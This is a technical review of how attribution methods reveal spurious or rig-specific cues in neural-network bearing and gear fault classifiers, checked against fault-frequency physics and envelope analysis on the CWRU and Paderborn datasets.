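# Spurious cues in machine fault classifiers: what attribution methods reveal and how to check them against bearing and gear physics

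## Background: fault classifiers, the cues they can use, and attribution methods

Bearings and gears carry the load in almost all rotating machinery, and both wear out. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, cite estimates that manufacturers make around ten billion rolling-element bearings a year and that operators replace roughly one billion, as a precaution or after a failure. Damage changes how a machine vibrates, and engineers have long used signal processing to diagnose it from vibration recordings. In the last decade or so, researchers have turned to deep neural networks, which learn the task from labelled recordings. A fault classifier is a model that assigns a machine recording to a class such as healthy, inner-race fault or outer-race fault. The races are the tracks on the inner and outer rings that the balls run in.

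Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, examined 18 papers on bearing diagnosis from 2025. Sixteen reported scores of 98% or more, five reported 100%, and half used the same laboratory dataset. A network can reach such a score by responding to damage, but also by responding to the test rig, the individual bearing or the position of the sensor if these correlate with the labels. In that case, the score is a poor guide to how well the network will work on another machine.

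Feature attribution is one way to tell these cases apart. It gives each part of an input a score, called an attribution, for how much that part contributed to one model output. Rotating machines suit this check unusually well because geometry and shaft speed determine how often a defect produces impacts. An engineer can compute this rate, called the defect's characteristic frequency, before seeing any attribution.

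### From vibration to diagnosis

An accelerometer on the housing near the bearing records vibration. Each time a ball rolls over a pit in the race, the impact makes the surrounding structure ring briefly at its resonance frequencies. The vibration then travels through metal to the sensor, and that path amplifies some frequencies and weakens others. Engineers call this effect the transfer function. So even the raw signal depends on the machine and the sensor mounting as well as the damage.

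Researchers next cut the recording into short segments, and each segment becomes one example with the label of its recording. Decker and colleagues gave their networks the raw waveform as 16,000 values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, covering a quarter of a second at 64,000 samples per second. Many others convert each segment into an image. Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, took half-second segments at 12,000 samples per second and computed a spectrogram, an image with time along one axis, frequency along the other and brightness showing energy. They slid a 256-sample window along the signal in steps of 128 samples. At each position, a Fourier transform gave the energy at each frequency, and the logarithm of that energy filled one column of the image. They then resized the image to 112 by 112 pixels and stretched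 its brightness over the full range.

A convolutional neural network slides small filters over the spectrogram, combines their responses over several layers and outputs one score per class. The class with the highest score is the diagnosis. The smaller of the two networks that Liefstingh and colleagues trained has 69,644 adjustable parameters and 12 outputs, one for each of eleven combinations of defect location and size and one for the normal class.

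Training adjusts the network's parameters until it makes few errors on the labelled segments, but doesn't specify how it should classify them. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set, and that developers have limited control over which one training finds. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects evidence that models often settle on an unintended feature when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant ones. Less noisy unintended features are a risk in fault diagnosis because the traces of a small defect are often faint compared with the rest of a working machine's vibration.

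### Two public datasets

Much of the evidence on which cues fault classifiers use comes from two collections of recordings. How each laboratory built its collection determines which cues a network can find in it.

The older one comes from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in Ohio. Its test stand is a two-horsepower electric motor coupled to a dynamometer, a device that applies a load, and the test bearings support the motor's shaft. CWRU's *Apparatus & Procedures* describes how the experimenters seeded single defects with electro-discharge machining, which erodes metal with sparks. Each defect is 7, 14, 21, 28 or 40 mils (thousandths of an inch) across, or about 0.2 to 1 mm, and is in the inner race, the outer race or a ball. The experimenters reinstalled the damaged bearing and recorded the motor's vibration at loads from 0 to 3 horsepower, with accelerometers on the housing at the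 drive end and the fan end.

Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) stress in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* that the dataset contains only one bearing for each combination of fault type, size and location, and only one pair of healthy bearings. Each bearing was recorded at every load. Dividing the healthy recordings between training and test data therefore puts the same two bearings in both sets, and no choice of split can prevent this leakage.

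The experimenters used SKF bearings for defects up to 21 mils and equivalent NTN bearings for larger ones. A classifier with a separate class for 28-mil defects could therefore, in principle, identify that class by the make of the bearing. Rosa and colleagues also note that the healthy recordings exist only at 48,000 samples per second, while most faulty ones were sampled at 12,000. They resampled the healthy signals to match, which can leave a trace near the top of the frequency range that is unrelated to the bearing's health.

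Paderborn University in Germany published its dataset in 2016 with more bearings and better documentation. Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues (2016), in *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems*, recorded 32 ball bearings of one standard size: 6 healthy, 12 with artificial damage and 14 with damage that developed in use. Seven of the 12 artificially damaged bearings have the defect in the outer ring and five in the inner ring. The team made these defects by spark erosion (a trench 0.25 mm long), by drilling (holes of 0.9 to 3 mm) and by hand with an electric engraver (1 to 4 mm).

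To produce natural damage, the team ran bearings in a separate rig under excessive radial load and with thin oil, which speeds up fatigue. Of 108 bearings, 18 developed damage. About 70% of the damage was pitting from fatigue, and nearly all the rest was indentations from debris. The 14 naturally damaged bearings in the dataset include three with damage in both rings. Lessmeier and colleagues suspected that the spark-eroded and drilled defects, with their abrupt edges, would poorly represent real damage. Training a classifier only on artificial defects and testing it on natural ones is therefore a harder and more realistic test than CWRU can offer.

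All 32 bearings ran in the same test module, with an accelerometer on its housing sampled 64,000 times per second. The basic setting is 1,500 revolutions per minute, a load torque of 0.7 Nm and a radial force of 1,000 N. Each of the three other settings lowers one of these values, to 900 revolutions per minute, 0.1 Nm or 400 N. Paderborn University's *Data Sets and Download* lists 20 four-second measurements per setting, or a little over five minutes per bearing across the four settings.

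### Three kinds of cue

A property of a recording can serve as a cue only if it varies with the label. At CWRU and Paderborn, the experimenters ran every bearing through the same range of loads, so load alone barely distinguishes the labels. The bearing's identity, however, fully determines the label, because each damaged bearing has the same diagnosis in all its recordings.

A *spurious cue* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data although the fault does not cause it. Bearing identity is the standard example. Vieira and colleagues describe how a model may learn to recognise individual bearings and memorise their fault labels. They also describe electrical or mechanical interference that is present in all the faulty recordings and none of the healthy ones. Mains hum could follow this pattern if someone rerouted a cable between two sessions. Bearing mounting, sensor position,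 load and speed can also be spurious cues when the recording plan ties them to the labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites a similar problem in sheet-metal manufacturing, where models of product quality prioritised production speed, which was irrelevant, over the forces on the metal.

A *rig-specific cue* is a feature that the fault may change but whose form depends on the particular machine, mounting or sensor. The most important example for bearings is the level of a resonance, which appears in a spectrogram as a bright horizontal band. Liefstingh and colleagues attribute these bands mainly to the transfer function, which differs for each combination of machine and sensor, but they add that a defect can alter the transfer function too. A stronger band at 3 kHz could therefore result from damage on one rig and be normal on a healthy machine on another.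 The form can also vary on a single rig. When Liefstingh and colleagues grouped their attribution maps for a given CWRU defect by pattern, the groups corresponded to sensor locations.

A *transferable signature* carries over to other machines, and the clearest one is the rhythm of the impacts. Lessmeier and colleagues found the outer-race defect of one Paderborn bearing at 76.25 Hz while the shaft turned 25 times a second, or about three impacts per turn. The same bearing in another machine would produce the same number of impacts per turn, even if they excited a different resonance. A classifier can use this rhythm only if its input preserves it, and some inputs may not. The spectrogram windows of Liefstingh and colleagues last 21 ms, longer than the 13 ms between impacts at 76 Hz. An image with those settings would blur neighbouring impacts together and leave the resonance bands as the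 most visible structure.

Rig-specific cues are harder to judge than spurious cues or transferable signatures, because whether they are objectionable depends on what the classifier is for. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, so a resonance that damage strengthens is not spurious in that sense. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* instead defines a feature's correlation with the label as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Bell and Wang reviewed how machine-learning researchers use the term and found that few papers rely on a causal definition. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, does not generalise to new data, is not something a human would use, or does harm.

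Those four objections do not all apply to the resonance. It is relevant, since damage affects it, and a technician who has listened to one pump for ten years may well use it, but it will probably not generalise to a different pump. The resonance level may be a good indicator for a plant that monitors a single machine through a permanently fixed sensor, but relying on it is a defect in a classifier sold for thousands of machines. Many real uses lie in between. Vieira and colleagues consider a machine whose bearings the operator replaces at maintenance, and they ask for test data from bearings that were not used in training. A resonance cue might still work after such a replacement, but features specific to the old bearing will not. The word "spurious" is therefore best kept for features that the fault does not cause. Whether a rig-specific cue is a defect in the model depends on the intended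 use, which has to be stated first.

### Five attribution methods

Decker and colleagues state mathematically the problem that attribution methods share. A model output, such as the score for "outer-race fault", is a function $f$ of an input $x$ whose $d$ parts are pixels of a spectrogram or samples of a waveform. An attribution method returns a vector $\phi$ of the same length, in which $\phi_i$ measures the influence of part $x_i$ on $f(x)$. Some methods work backwards through the network using gradients or similar quantities. Others change the input and measure how the output changes. Several need a *reference input* to represent "nothing there", and the result can depend heavily on which reference is chosen.

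**Grad-CAM** works on the feature maps of a convolutional layer, the grids $A^k$ that hold the responses of its filters. For class $c$ with score $y^c$, it averages the gradient of the score over the $Z$ cells of each map to get a weight, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

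It needs no reference input, but its coarse resolution is a weakness for this subject. In the smaller network of Liefstingh and colleagues, the map has 37 by 37 cells for a frequency range of 6,000 Hz, so each cell spans about 160 Hz, more than twice the 76 Hz of the Paderborn example.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides the relevance it has received among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

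$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ in the next layer. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what bias terms absorb, and the relevance that reaches the input is the attribution. Practitioners use several variants of the rule, mostly to keep small denominators from producing very large values. LRP has no explicit reference input, but under this basic rule zero acts as one, because an input value of zero receives no relevance.

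**Integrated gradients** requires a reference input $x'$ from the start. It moves in a straight line from $x'$ to the recording $x$, collects the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The values add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the two outputs. For a waveform, the usual reference is a row of zeros, which corresponds to a machine at rest. In a logarithmic spectrogram, zero is an arbitrary brightness. A healthy recording could also serve as the reference, but CWRU has only one healthy pair of bearings, so the attribution would mix the effect of damage with differences between individual bearings.

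**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) treats the model as a black box. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024) describe the steps in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*. LIME makes many altered copies $z'$ of the input, typically by adding noise, and runs the model on them. It gives each copy a weight $\exp(-d(x,z')^2/\sigma^2)$ that shrinks with its distance from the original, then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how local the explanation is. For images and signals, users often replace whole patches instead of adding noise, and the replacement value then serves as the reference input.

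**SHAP** (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who contributed to it jointly. The players are the parts of the input. For each subset $S$ of the other parts, SHAP asks how much the output changes when part $i$ joins, and takes a weighted average over all subsets:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

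The value $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the parts in $S$ keep their actual values and the rest take values from a set of background examples, called the reference. If the reference contains healthy recordings, the attribution explains why the output differs from the model's usual output for a healthy machine; if it contains a mixture of all classes, the attribution explains the difference from the overall average. The number of subsets doubles with each additional part, so every practical version of SHAP must approximate the attributions for a waveform of 16,000 samples.

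### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model used, and *plausible* if it matches what an expert would expect to see. The two properties are independent, but it is easy to mistake a plausible attribution for a faithful one.

Suppose a classifier recognises faulty recordings by mains hum at 50 Hz. A faithful attribution method will highlight 50 Hz. This will look absurd to a bearing engineer, which is useful because it exposes the spurious cue. An unfaithful method might highlight the impacts in the same recording because they are the most energetic part of the signal. The engineer would then see the expected pattern and trust the model, even though it does not use the impacts to classify the recording.

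Comparing attributions with characteristic frequencies tests their plausibility. Decker and colleagues use this comparison to measure how well a model's logic matches expert reasoning, but the result describes the model only to the extent that the attribution is faithful. Poor agreement is also ambiguous, because the classifier may depend on the rig or the identity of the bearing, the attribution method may have misdescribed a sound classifier, or the classifier may have found a real effect of damage outside the frequencies the engineer checked.

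Testing faithfulness requires a different kind of evidence, which comes from changing the input or the model. If an attribution marks a frequency band as decisive, removing that band should change the output much more than removing an unmarked one. Liefstingh and colleagues paired their Grad-CAM maps with altered spectrograms for this purpose. However, a recording with a band missing may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output can then change because the input is unfamiliar, whether or not the band mattered to the original diagnosis.

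## What bearing and gear physics predicts, and what it leaves open

Even a correctly mounted and well-lubricated bearing eventually fails through fatigue. *A Review of Rolling Element Bearing Vibration "Detection, Diagnosis and Prognosis"* (Howard, 1994) describes how repeated loading opens tiny cracks below the surface of a race. The cracks grow until they reach the surface, where a flake of metal breaks away and leaves a pit, or spall. Each loaded ball that reaches the spall suddenly loses its support, and the change of force jolts the bearing. Because a cage holds the balls at equal distances, the impacts come at nearly equal intervals as long as the shaft speed is constant.

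### How geometry sets the impact rate

The interval depends on five quantities. The shaft and inner ring turn together $f_r$ times a second while the outer ring stays still. The bearing has $N$ balls of diameter $B$, and their centres lie on a circle of diameter $P$, the pitch diameter. The contact angle $\theta$ is the angle between the line of force through a ball and the radial direction. It is close to zero in a ball bearing that carries only a radial load.

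Howard's derivation assumes that the balls roll without slipping. The inner race touches them along a circle of diameter $P-B\cos\theta$, so its surface moves at a speed of $\pi f_r(P-B\cos\theta)$. A ball between this moving surface and the stationary outer race advances at half that speed, as a log does under a moving plank. Dividing by $\pi P$, the distance a ball covers in one lap, gives the number of laps per second. The cage travels with the balls, so this is the cage frequency, also called the fundamental train frequency:

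$$f_{\text{cage}}=\frac{f_r}{2}\,(1-\gamma),\qquad \gamma=\frac{B}{P}\cos\theta$$

In one turn of the cage, all $N$ balls pass a given point on the outer race. The inner race turns faster than the cage, so a point on it overtakes the balls at a rate set by the difference between the two speeds. This gives the ball pass frequencies of the outer race (BPFO) and the inner race (BPFI):

$$\text{BPFO}=N f_{\text{cage}}=\frac{N f_r}{2}(1-\gamma),\qquad \text{BPFI}=N\,(f_r-f_{\text{cage}})=\frac{N f_r}{2}(1+\gamma)$$

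Each ball also spins about its own axis. The ball spin frequency (BSF) is the speed of the inner race relative to the cage, multiplied by the ratio of the race's diameter to the ball's:

$$\text{BSF}=\frac{P f_r}{2B}\,(1-\gamma^2)$$

A pit on a ball can strike the inner and outer races once each per spin, so its impacts come at twice the BSF. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa, 2025) uses the same four formulas. If the outer ring also turns, Howard's general version replaces $f_r$ in the ball pass formulas with the difference between the two ring speeds.

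*CS-SHAP* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which presents a version of SHAP for vibration signals, lists fault frequencies for the CWRU drive-end bearing at 30 turns per second: 162.45 Hz for BPFI and 107.55 Hz for BPFO. Adding the two formulas cancels $\gamma$ and leaves $\text{BPFO}+\text{BPFI}=N f_r$. The two frequencies add up to 270 Hz, which is nine times 30, so the bearing has nine balls. The paper gives the number as 12, which is incompatible with its own frequencies. This sum is a quick check on any list of fault frequencies that catches a wrong ball count or shaft speed but not a wrong diameter, because $\gamma$ cancels.

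The two values differ by 54.9 Hz, which equals $N f_r\gamma$, so $\gamma$ is about 0.203. The cage then turns 11.95 times a second, and each ball spins about 70.7 times a second if the contact angle is zero.

The BPFO formula can be checked against a measurement on the Paderborn bearings. *Physics-Informed Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification Under Variable Operating Conditions Using Transfer Learning* (Alam, Ahsan and Raman, 2025) lists eight balls of 6.75 mm on a pitch diameter of 28.55 mm. At 25 turns per second, the formula gives a BPFO of 76.36 Hz. Lessmeier and colleagues measured 76.25 Hz, about 0.1% lower.

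### Carrier, modulation and the envelope

An impact can set resonances ringing because a short blow contains a wide range of frequencies. Chen and colleagues simulate the ringing as a train of decaying sine waves:

$$x(t)=\sum_{k}e^{-\beta\,(t-k/f_m)}\,\sin\!\big(2\pi f_c\,(t-k/f_m)\big)$$

Each term starts at the time of its impact, $k/f_m$. The carrier frequency $f_c$ is the resonance, usually thousands of hertz. The modulation frequency $f_m$ is the rate at which the impacts repeat, which equals BPFO or BPFI for a race defect. The constant $\beta$ sets how fast the ringing dies away.

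An ordinary spectrum of this signal shows little at $f_m$ itself, because the structure barely responds at that low frequency. If the impacts were perfectly regular, all the energy would sit at exact multiples of $f_m$, and the multiples nearest the resonance would be the tallest. With a BPFO of 107.55 Hz and a resonance near 2,870 Hz, these are the 26th and 27th multiples, at 2,796 and 2,904 Hz. In a real bearing, the interval between impacts varies slightly. A 1% uncertainty is about 1 Hz at BPFO but 29 Hz at the 27th multiple, more than a quarter of the gap between neighbouring lines. The high lines therefore smear into a hump that shows where the resonance is but gives little information about the impact rate.

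Envelope analysis recovers the rate in three steps, as Alam and colleagues describe. A band-pass filter keeps only the frequencies around the resonance. The Hilbert transform then yields the outline of the ringing, and a Fourier transform of that outline shows how often it rises and falls. Engineers used to do this with analogue hardware, in which a rectifier and a smoothing circuit followed the filter, as Brüel & Kjær's *Envelope analysis* explains.

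The Hilbert transform, written $\mathcal H$, shifts every frequency component by a quarter of a cycle, which turns a cosine into a sine. Suppose the filtered signal is $x(t)=A(t)\cos(2\pi f_c t)$, with an amplitude $A(t)$ that changes slowly compared with the carrier. Its transform is then $A(t)\sin(2\pi f_c t)$, and since the squares of a sine and a cosine add up to one, the carrier disappears:

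$$\sqrt{x(t)^2+\mathcal H[x](t)^2}=A(t)$$

The amplitude $A(t)$ jumps at each impact and then decays. Its spectrum, called the envelope spectrum, has peaks at the impact rate and its multiples, at low frequencies where small irregularities have little effect. Engineers look for BPFO and BPFI in the envelope spectrum, so Decker and colleagues translate their attributions into it before judging them.

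The choice of filter band matters in a noisy machine because the envelope follows a pump or a pair of gears if either dominates the band. Howard rates how hard it is to find a bearing fault in different machines, giving 1 to fans and electric motors, 4 to industrial gearboxes, 7 to helicopter transmissions and 10 to machines with extreme noise, such as rocket engines. A laboratory rig with the sensor on the bearing housing belongs at the easy end.

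### Sidebands from the load zone

A radial load presses the balls against only part of the bearing, the load zone. A pit in the stationary outer race stays where it is, so each ball strikes it with about the same force. A pit in the inner race travels with the shaft. It enters and leaves the load zone once per turn, and its impacts grow and fade in step. Its distance from the sensor changes at the same rate. In the simplest case, the strength of the impacts follows $1+m\cos(2\pi f_r t)$, where $m$ is the depth of the variation, and multiplying this by the line at BPFI gives

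$$\big(1+m\cos 2\pi f_r t\big)\cos(2\pi\,\text{BPFI}\,t)=\cos(2\pi\,\text{BPFI}\,t)+\tfrac m2\cos\!\big(2\pi(\text{BPFI}+f_r)t\big)+\tfrac m2\cos\!\big(2\pi(\text{BPFI}-f_r)t\big)$$

The two extra lines are sidebands, which lie at 132.45 and 192.45 Hz for the CWRU bearing at a shaft speed of 30 Hz. Howard recounts that McFadden and Smith built a full model of this mechanism in 1984 and confirmed it on a test rig, where an inner-race defect produced lines at multiples of shaft speed as well as BPFI with its sidebands. The turning shaft thus modulates the strength of the impacts, and the impacts in turn modulate the resonance.

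The same reasoning applies to a damaged ball, which travels through the load zone with the cage. The table lists the predictions for the CWRU bearing under a steady radial load.

| Defect | Impact rate | Multiple of shaft speed | Rate at 30 Hz | Sideband spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer race | BPFO | 3.585 | 107.55 Hz | none |
| Inner race | BPFI | 5.415 | 162.45 Hz | 30 Hz (shaft) |
| Ball | 2 × BSF | 4.715 | 141.4 Hz | 11.95 Hz (cage) |

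The load is seldom constant. An unbalanced shaft exerts a rotating force on the bearing, which gives the signal from an outer-race defect sidebands spaced at the shaft rate too. Balls of slightly different diameters add sidebands at the cage rate. Shaft-rate sidebands around BPFI support a diagnosis of inner-race damage, but the spacing alone does not identify the damaged race.

Ball defects produce the least regular signals in practice, because a ball can change its axis of spin so that the pit misses the races for a while. Chen and colleagues found no sharp line at 141 Hz in the CWRU recordings of a ball fault, and describe modulation spread between 0 and 200 Hz around a carrier of 3.3 kHz.

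### A pair of gears

Gears vibrate even in perfect condition, because the contact force rises and falls as each pair of teeth takes over from the last. This happens at the gear mesh frequency, which is a gear's number of teeth times its rotation frequency and is the same for both gears in a pair.

Chen and colleagues recorded a helical gearbox whose driving gear turns 30 times a second and whose driven gear turns 7.683 times a second, with a mesh frequency of 630 Hz. The driving gear therefore has 630/30 = 21 teeth, and the driven gear has 630/7.683 = 82. A damaged tooth disturbs the meshing once per turn of its own gear, so damage on the driving gear should produce sidebands 30 Hz either side of the mesh frequency, at 600 and 660 Hz. Damage on the driven gear should produce sidebands 7.683 Hz either side, at about 622.3 and 637.7 Hz. Similar pairs surround the multiples of the mesh frequency,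 beginning with 1,260 Hz.

The gearbox recordings have three damage classes: wear, pitting and a cracked tooth. Chen and colleagues found modulation at the driven gear's rate in all three, both around the mesh frequency or its double and around resonances between 2.1 and 2.3 kHz. The pitting recordings also show modulation at the driving gear's rate. Modulation at the driven gear's rate points to that gear but does not distinguish a crack from wear. An attribution that highlights this rate, 7.683 Hz, would be consistent with the physics for any of the three classes and could not explain how a classifier tells them apart.

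### Frequencies that follow the shaft

Every formula above contains the shaft speed as a factor, so if the shaft slows by 10%, BPFO, BPFI, the mesh frequency and all the sideband spacings also fall by 10%. Structural resonances and mains interference do not change frequency. Engineers therefore often express frequencies as orders, or multiples of shaft speed. The CWRU outer-race defect has an order of 3.585 at any speed, while a resonance at 3 kHz has an order of 100 at 30 turns per second and 200 at 15.

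When a dataset mixes speeds, different defects can produce nearly the same frequency in hertz. At Paderborn's usual 1,500 revolutions per minute, BPFO is 76.4 Hz. At 900 revolutions per minute, BPFI is 74.2 Hz. A network that learned to associate energy near 75 Hz in the envelope with outer-race damage could be right at the higher speed but mistake inner-race damage for outer-race damage at the lower one. In orders, BPFO is 3.05 and BPFI is 4.95 at both speeds.

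Recordings at a second speed can also separate two sources that have the same frequency at the first. The healthy CWRU recordings that Chen and colleagues used have a strong component at 360 Hz, which they label as 12 times the shaft speed of 30 Hz. It is also six times 60 Hz, the American mains frequency. The shaft turned slightly slower than 30 Hz, and its speed fell with load. *Normal Baseline Data*, published with the dataset by CWRU's Case School of Engineering, lists 1,797 revolutions per minute without load and 1,772, 1,750 and 1,730 at loads of 1, 2 and 3 horsepower. A component at 12 times shaft speed would therefore move from 359 Hz without load to 346 Hz at 3 horsepower, while a mains harmonic would stay at 360 Hz. That difference is large enough to see, so comparing recordings at different loads could show which source produces the component. The test is less conclusive for a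 motor on a variable-frequency drive, because the frequency of its electrical supply changes with speed.

Scaling with speed shows only that a component comes from something that rotates. Healthy gears and a slightly unbalanced shaft produce components that scale with speed, just as a damaged race does. The strength of a fault's signature also changes with speed. According to Howard, the energy of an impact grows with the square of the velocity, so a drop from 1,500 to 900 revolutions per minute would leave about 36% of that energy. A classifier could miss a fault at the lower speed because the impacts are too weak, even if it had learned the correct order.

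### How precisely a recording can match the prediction

Balls in a real bearing slip a little, especially at high speed and light load, so the measured frequencies differ from those the formulas predict. Decker and colleagues allow for deviations of up to 2%, which is about 2 Hz at the CWRU bearing's BPFO and about 21 Hz at its tenth multiple.

An inaccurate shaft speed can use up most of this allowance. Chen and colleagues computed their fault frequencies for 1,800 revolutions per minute, but they used the recordings at 1 horsepower, where the listed speed is 1,772. The correct values are 105.9 Hz for BPFO and 159.9 Hz for BPFI, both 1.6% lower than the values they give.

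Segment length also limits frequency resolution. A Fourier transform of a segment that lasts $T$ seconds has points spaced $1/T$ hertz apart. Chen and colleagues cut their signals into segments of 2,000 samples at 12,000 samples per second, so each lasts a sixth of a second and the spacing is 6 Hz. This is fine enough to separate BPFO from BPFI and to resolve sidebands 30 Hz away. However, the driven gear of the gearbox turns only 1.28 times during a segment. Its sidebands are little more than one point from the mesh line, and a modulation peak at its rotation rate looks the same as one at 5 or 8 Hz. Interpolating the spectrum makes the curve smoother but doesn't separate the lines. Longer segments do, but they leave fewer training examples and give the speed more time to drift.

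When points in the spectrum are 6 Hz apart, a 2% deviation from slip exceeds that spacing only above 300 Hz. The search band around each predicted frequency has to cover whichever is larger, the deviation or the spacing, but a wider band includes more of an attribution by chance.

### Damage without the expected lines

The formulas describe one small pit with sharp edges, and the pattern changes as damage grows. Howard explains that each new spall adds its own series of impacts, while the edges of old ones wear down and produce less sharp impacts. With several defects, some lines in the spectrum reinforce each other and others cancel. Two equal pits on the outer race, half a ball spacing apart, would double the rate of impacts, so the line at BPFO would vanish and the one at twice BPFO would grow. If the damage spreads further, the balls move so irregularly that individual impacts blur together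 and the periodic pattern fades, so a badly damaged bearing can match the formulas less well than a slightly damaged one.

Other kinds of failure never produce the pattern. Abrasive wear, corrosion and poor lubrication make rough surfaces rub against each other, which sends small random impulses into the structure and excites all its resonances. Balls that wear unevenly cause vibration at the cage frequency, and a race worn out of round causes it at multiples of shaft speed. Howard notes that a bearing with a failing cage or too little lubricant may give little or no warning in its vibration before it seizes.

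Even a localised defect can fail to produce the expected peaks in the envelope spectrum. Decker and colleagues show the spectra of two Paderborn recordings of real outer-race damage, one with strong peaks at BPFO and its multiples and the other with none. To test how well these frequencies alone reveal a fault, they built a simple detector that reports one whenever their share of the envelope energy exceeds a threshold. On real damage, it found 75% of the faulty recordings, and 70% of its alarms were correct, even though the threshold had been chosen to suit those recordings. An expert who also filtered the signal would probably do better, but the result suggests that a sizeable minority of faulty recordings lack a clear peak and that a classifier must use something else to detect them.

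Alam and colleagues build bearing physics into training by penalising their network whenever it predicts an outer-race fault but the envelope amplitude at BPFO is below a threshold. They apply a corresponding rule to the inner race. If a faulty recording has a weak peak, the penalty pushes the network away from the correct answer. They limit this effect by setting the threshold low, at the 5th, 10th or 15th percentile of the amplitudes.

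### The healthy class

No formula gives a frequency for the healthy state. Physics predicts only that the spectral lines of a local defect should be absent or weak. This is a matter of degree, because the bands around the fault frequencies show some activity throughout a bearing's life, as Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa point out. When Decker and colleagues ran their detector on the recordings that included real damage, three in ten of its alarms were for healthy bearings.

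Healthy gears also produce prominent spectral lines. Chen and colleagues found lines at the mesh frequency and at twice that frequency in recordings of an undamaged gearbox, the second modulated at twice the driving gear's rotation rate. If an attribution for a "healthy" verdict falls on these lines, it marks real gear vibration, but the same lines would appear on a machine with a damaged bearing elsewhere. A classifier can also legitimately base the verdict on the absence of energy at BPFO and BPFI, but many attribution displays hide the influence of absent energy.

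### The carrier remains a measurement

Bearing geometry and shaft speed determine the modulation frequency but not the carrier frequency, which depends on the stiffness, mass and damping of everything around the bearing. For the CWRU recordings, Chen and colleagues report BPFI modulating carriers at 2.74 and 3.54 kHz, and BPFO modulating carriers at 2.87 and 3.4 kHz. They took these values from the same recordings whose classification they then explained. An attribution that highlights 2.87 kHz therefore agrees with the data, but bearing theory does not predict that value. An engineer who wants an independent check has to measure the resonances separately, for example by striking the stationary machine with an instrumented hammer.

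The carrier can also shift without any change in the damage, because the transfer function can change. Howard notes that the loss at high frequencies depends particularly on how well the surfaces at each joint fit together and on the fluid between them. Refitting a bearing may change both. Each CWRU defect is in its own bearing, so the gap between 2.74 kHz for the inner race and 2.87 kHz for the outer race could reflect the location of the defect or the way each bearing sat in its housing. Either way, a classifier could use the gap to separate the two classes.

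## Translating an attribution into frequencies and scoring it

Bearing and gear theory predicts characteristic frequencies, but the attribution for a network that takes the raw waveform gives one score per time sample, so the two cannot be compared directly. Decker and colleagues plotted two such attributions for a convolutional network that had correctly identified a fault, and neither gave a readable indication of how the network had done so. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) note in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* that time-domain scores mainly mark the moments of impact.

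Some researchers apply a Fourier transform to the scores themselves, which can mislead. Suppose a linear model's output is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, and both the weights and the recording are cosines at $f=107.55$ Hz, the BPFO of the CWRU bearing. Integrated gradients with a reference of zeros gives each sample the score $w_i x_i$, and

$$\cos^2(2\pi f t)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(2\pi\cdot 2f\,t)$$

The transformed attribution has peaks at zero and 215.1 Hz, and none at the frequency the model uses.

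A peak at the expected fault frequency can also mislead. If a network measures only the energy near a resonance, its attribution scores will be highest during the bursts of ringing, because that is where the energy is. In a recording of an outer-race fault, these bursts recur at BPFO, so the transformed scores will show a peak at BPFO even though the network does not use the repetition rate.

### Changing the domain of the attribution

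Decker and colleagues leave the model alone and change the quantities that receive scores. They start with a mapping $T$ that splits a recording $x$ into two parts. One part, $z$, is a representation that an engineer can read, such as a spectrum. The other, the residual $r$, holds whatever else is needed to rebuild the recording exactly:

$$T(x)=(z,r),\qquad T^{-1}(z,r)=x$$

They then put the inverse mapping in front of the trained model, which gives a new function of $z$:

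$$\tilde f(z;r)=f\big(T^{-1}(z,r)\big)$$

For the original recording, $\tilde f$ gives exactly the same output as $f$, so $f$ does not need retraining. Finally, an ordinary attribution method applied to $\tilde f$ varies $z$, holds $r$ fixed and returns one score for each component of $z$.

Their choice for bearings is the envelope spectrum. Besides the amplitude $A(t)$, the Hilbert transform gives an instantaneous phase $\psi(t)$, and the two together rebuild the recording as $x=A\cos\psi$. The mapping and its inverse are

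$$x+i\mathcal H[x]=A\,e^{i\psi},\qquad z=\mathcal F[A],\quad r=\psi,\qquad x=\mathcal F^{-1}[z]\,\cos r$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform. Written out for sample $n$ of a segment with $N$ samples, the inverse is

$$x_n=\cos\psi_n\cdot\frac1N\sum_k z_k\,e^{2\pi i kn/N}$$

With $\psi$ fixed, the inverse mapping is linear in $z$, so it amounts to one extra linear layer at the start of the network. Each component $z_k$ affects every sample, so the score for BPFO can include evidence from the whole segment.

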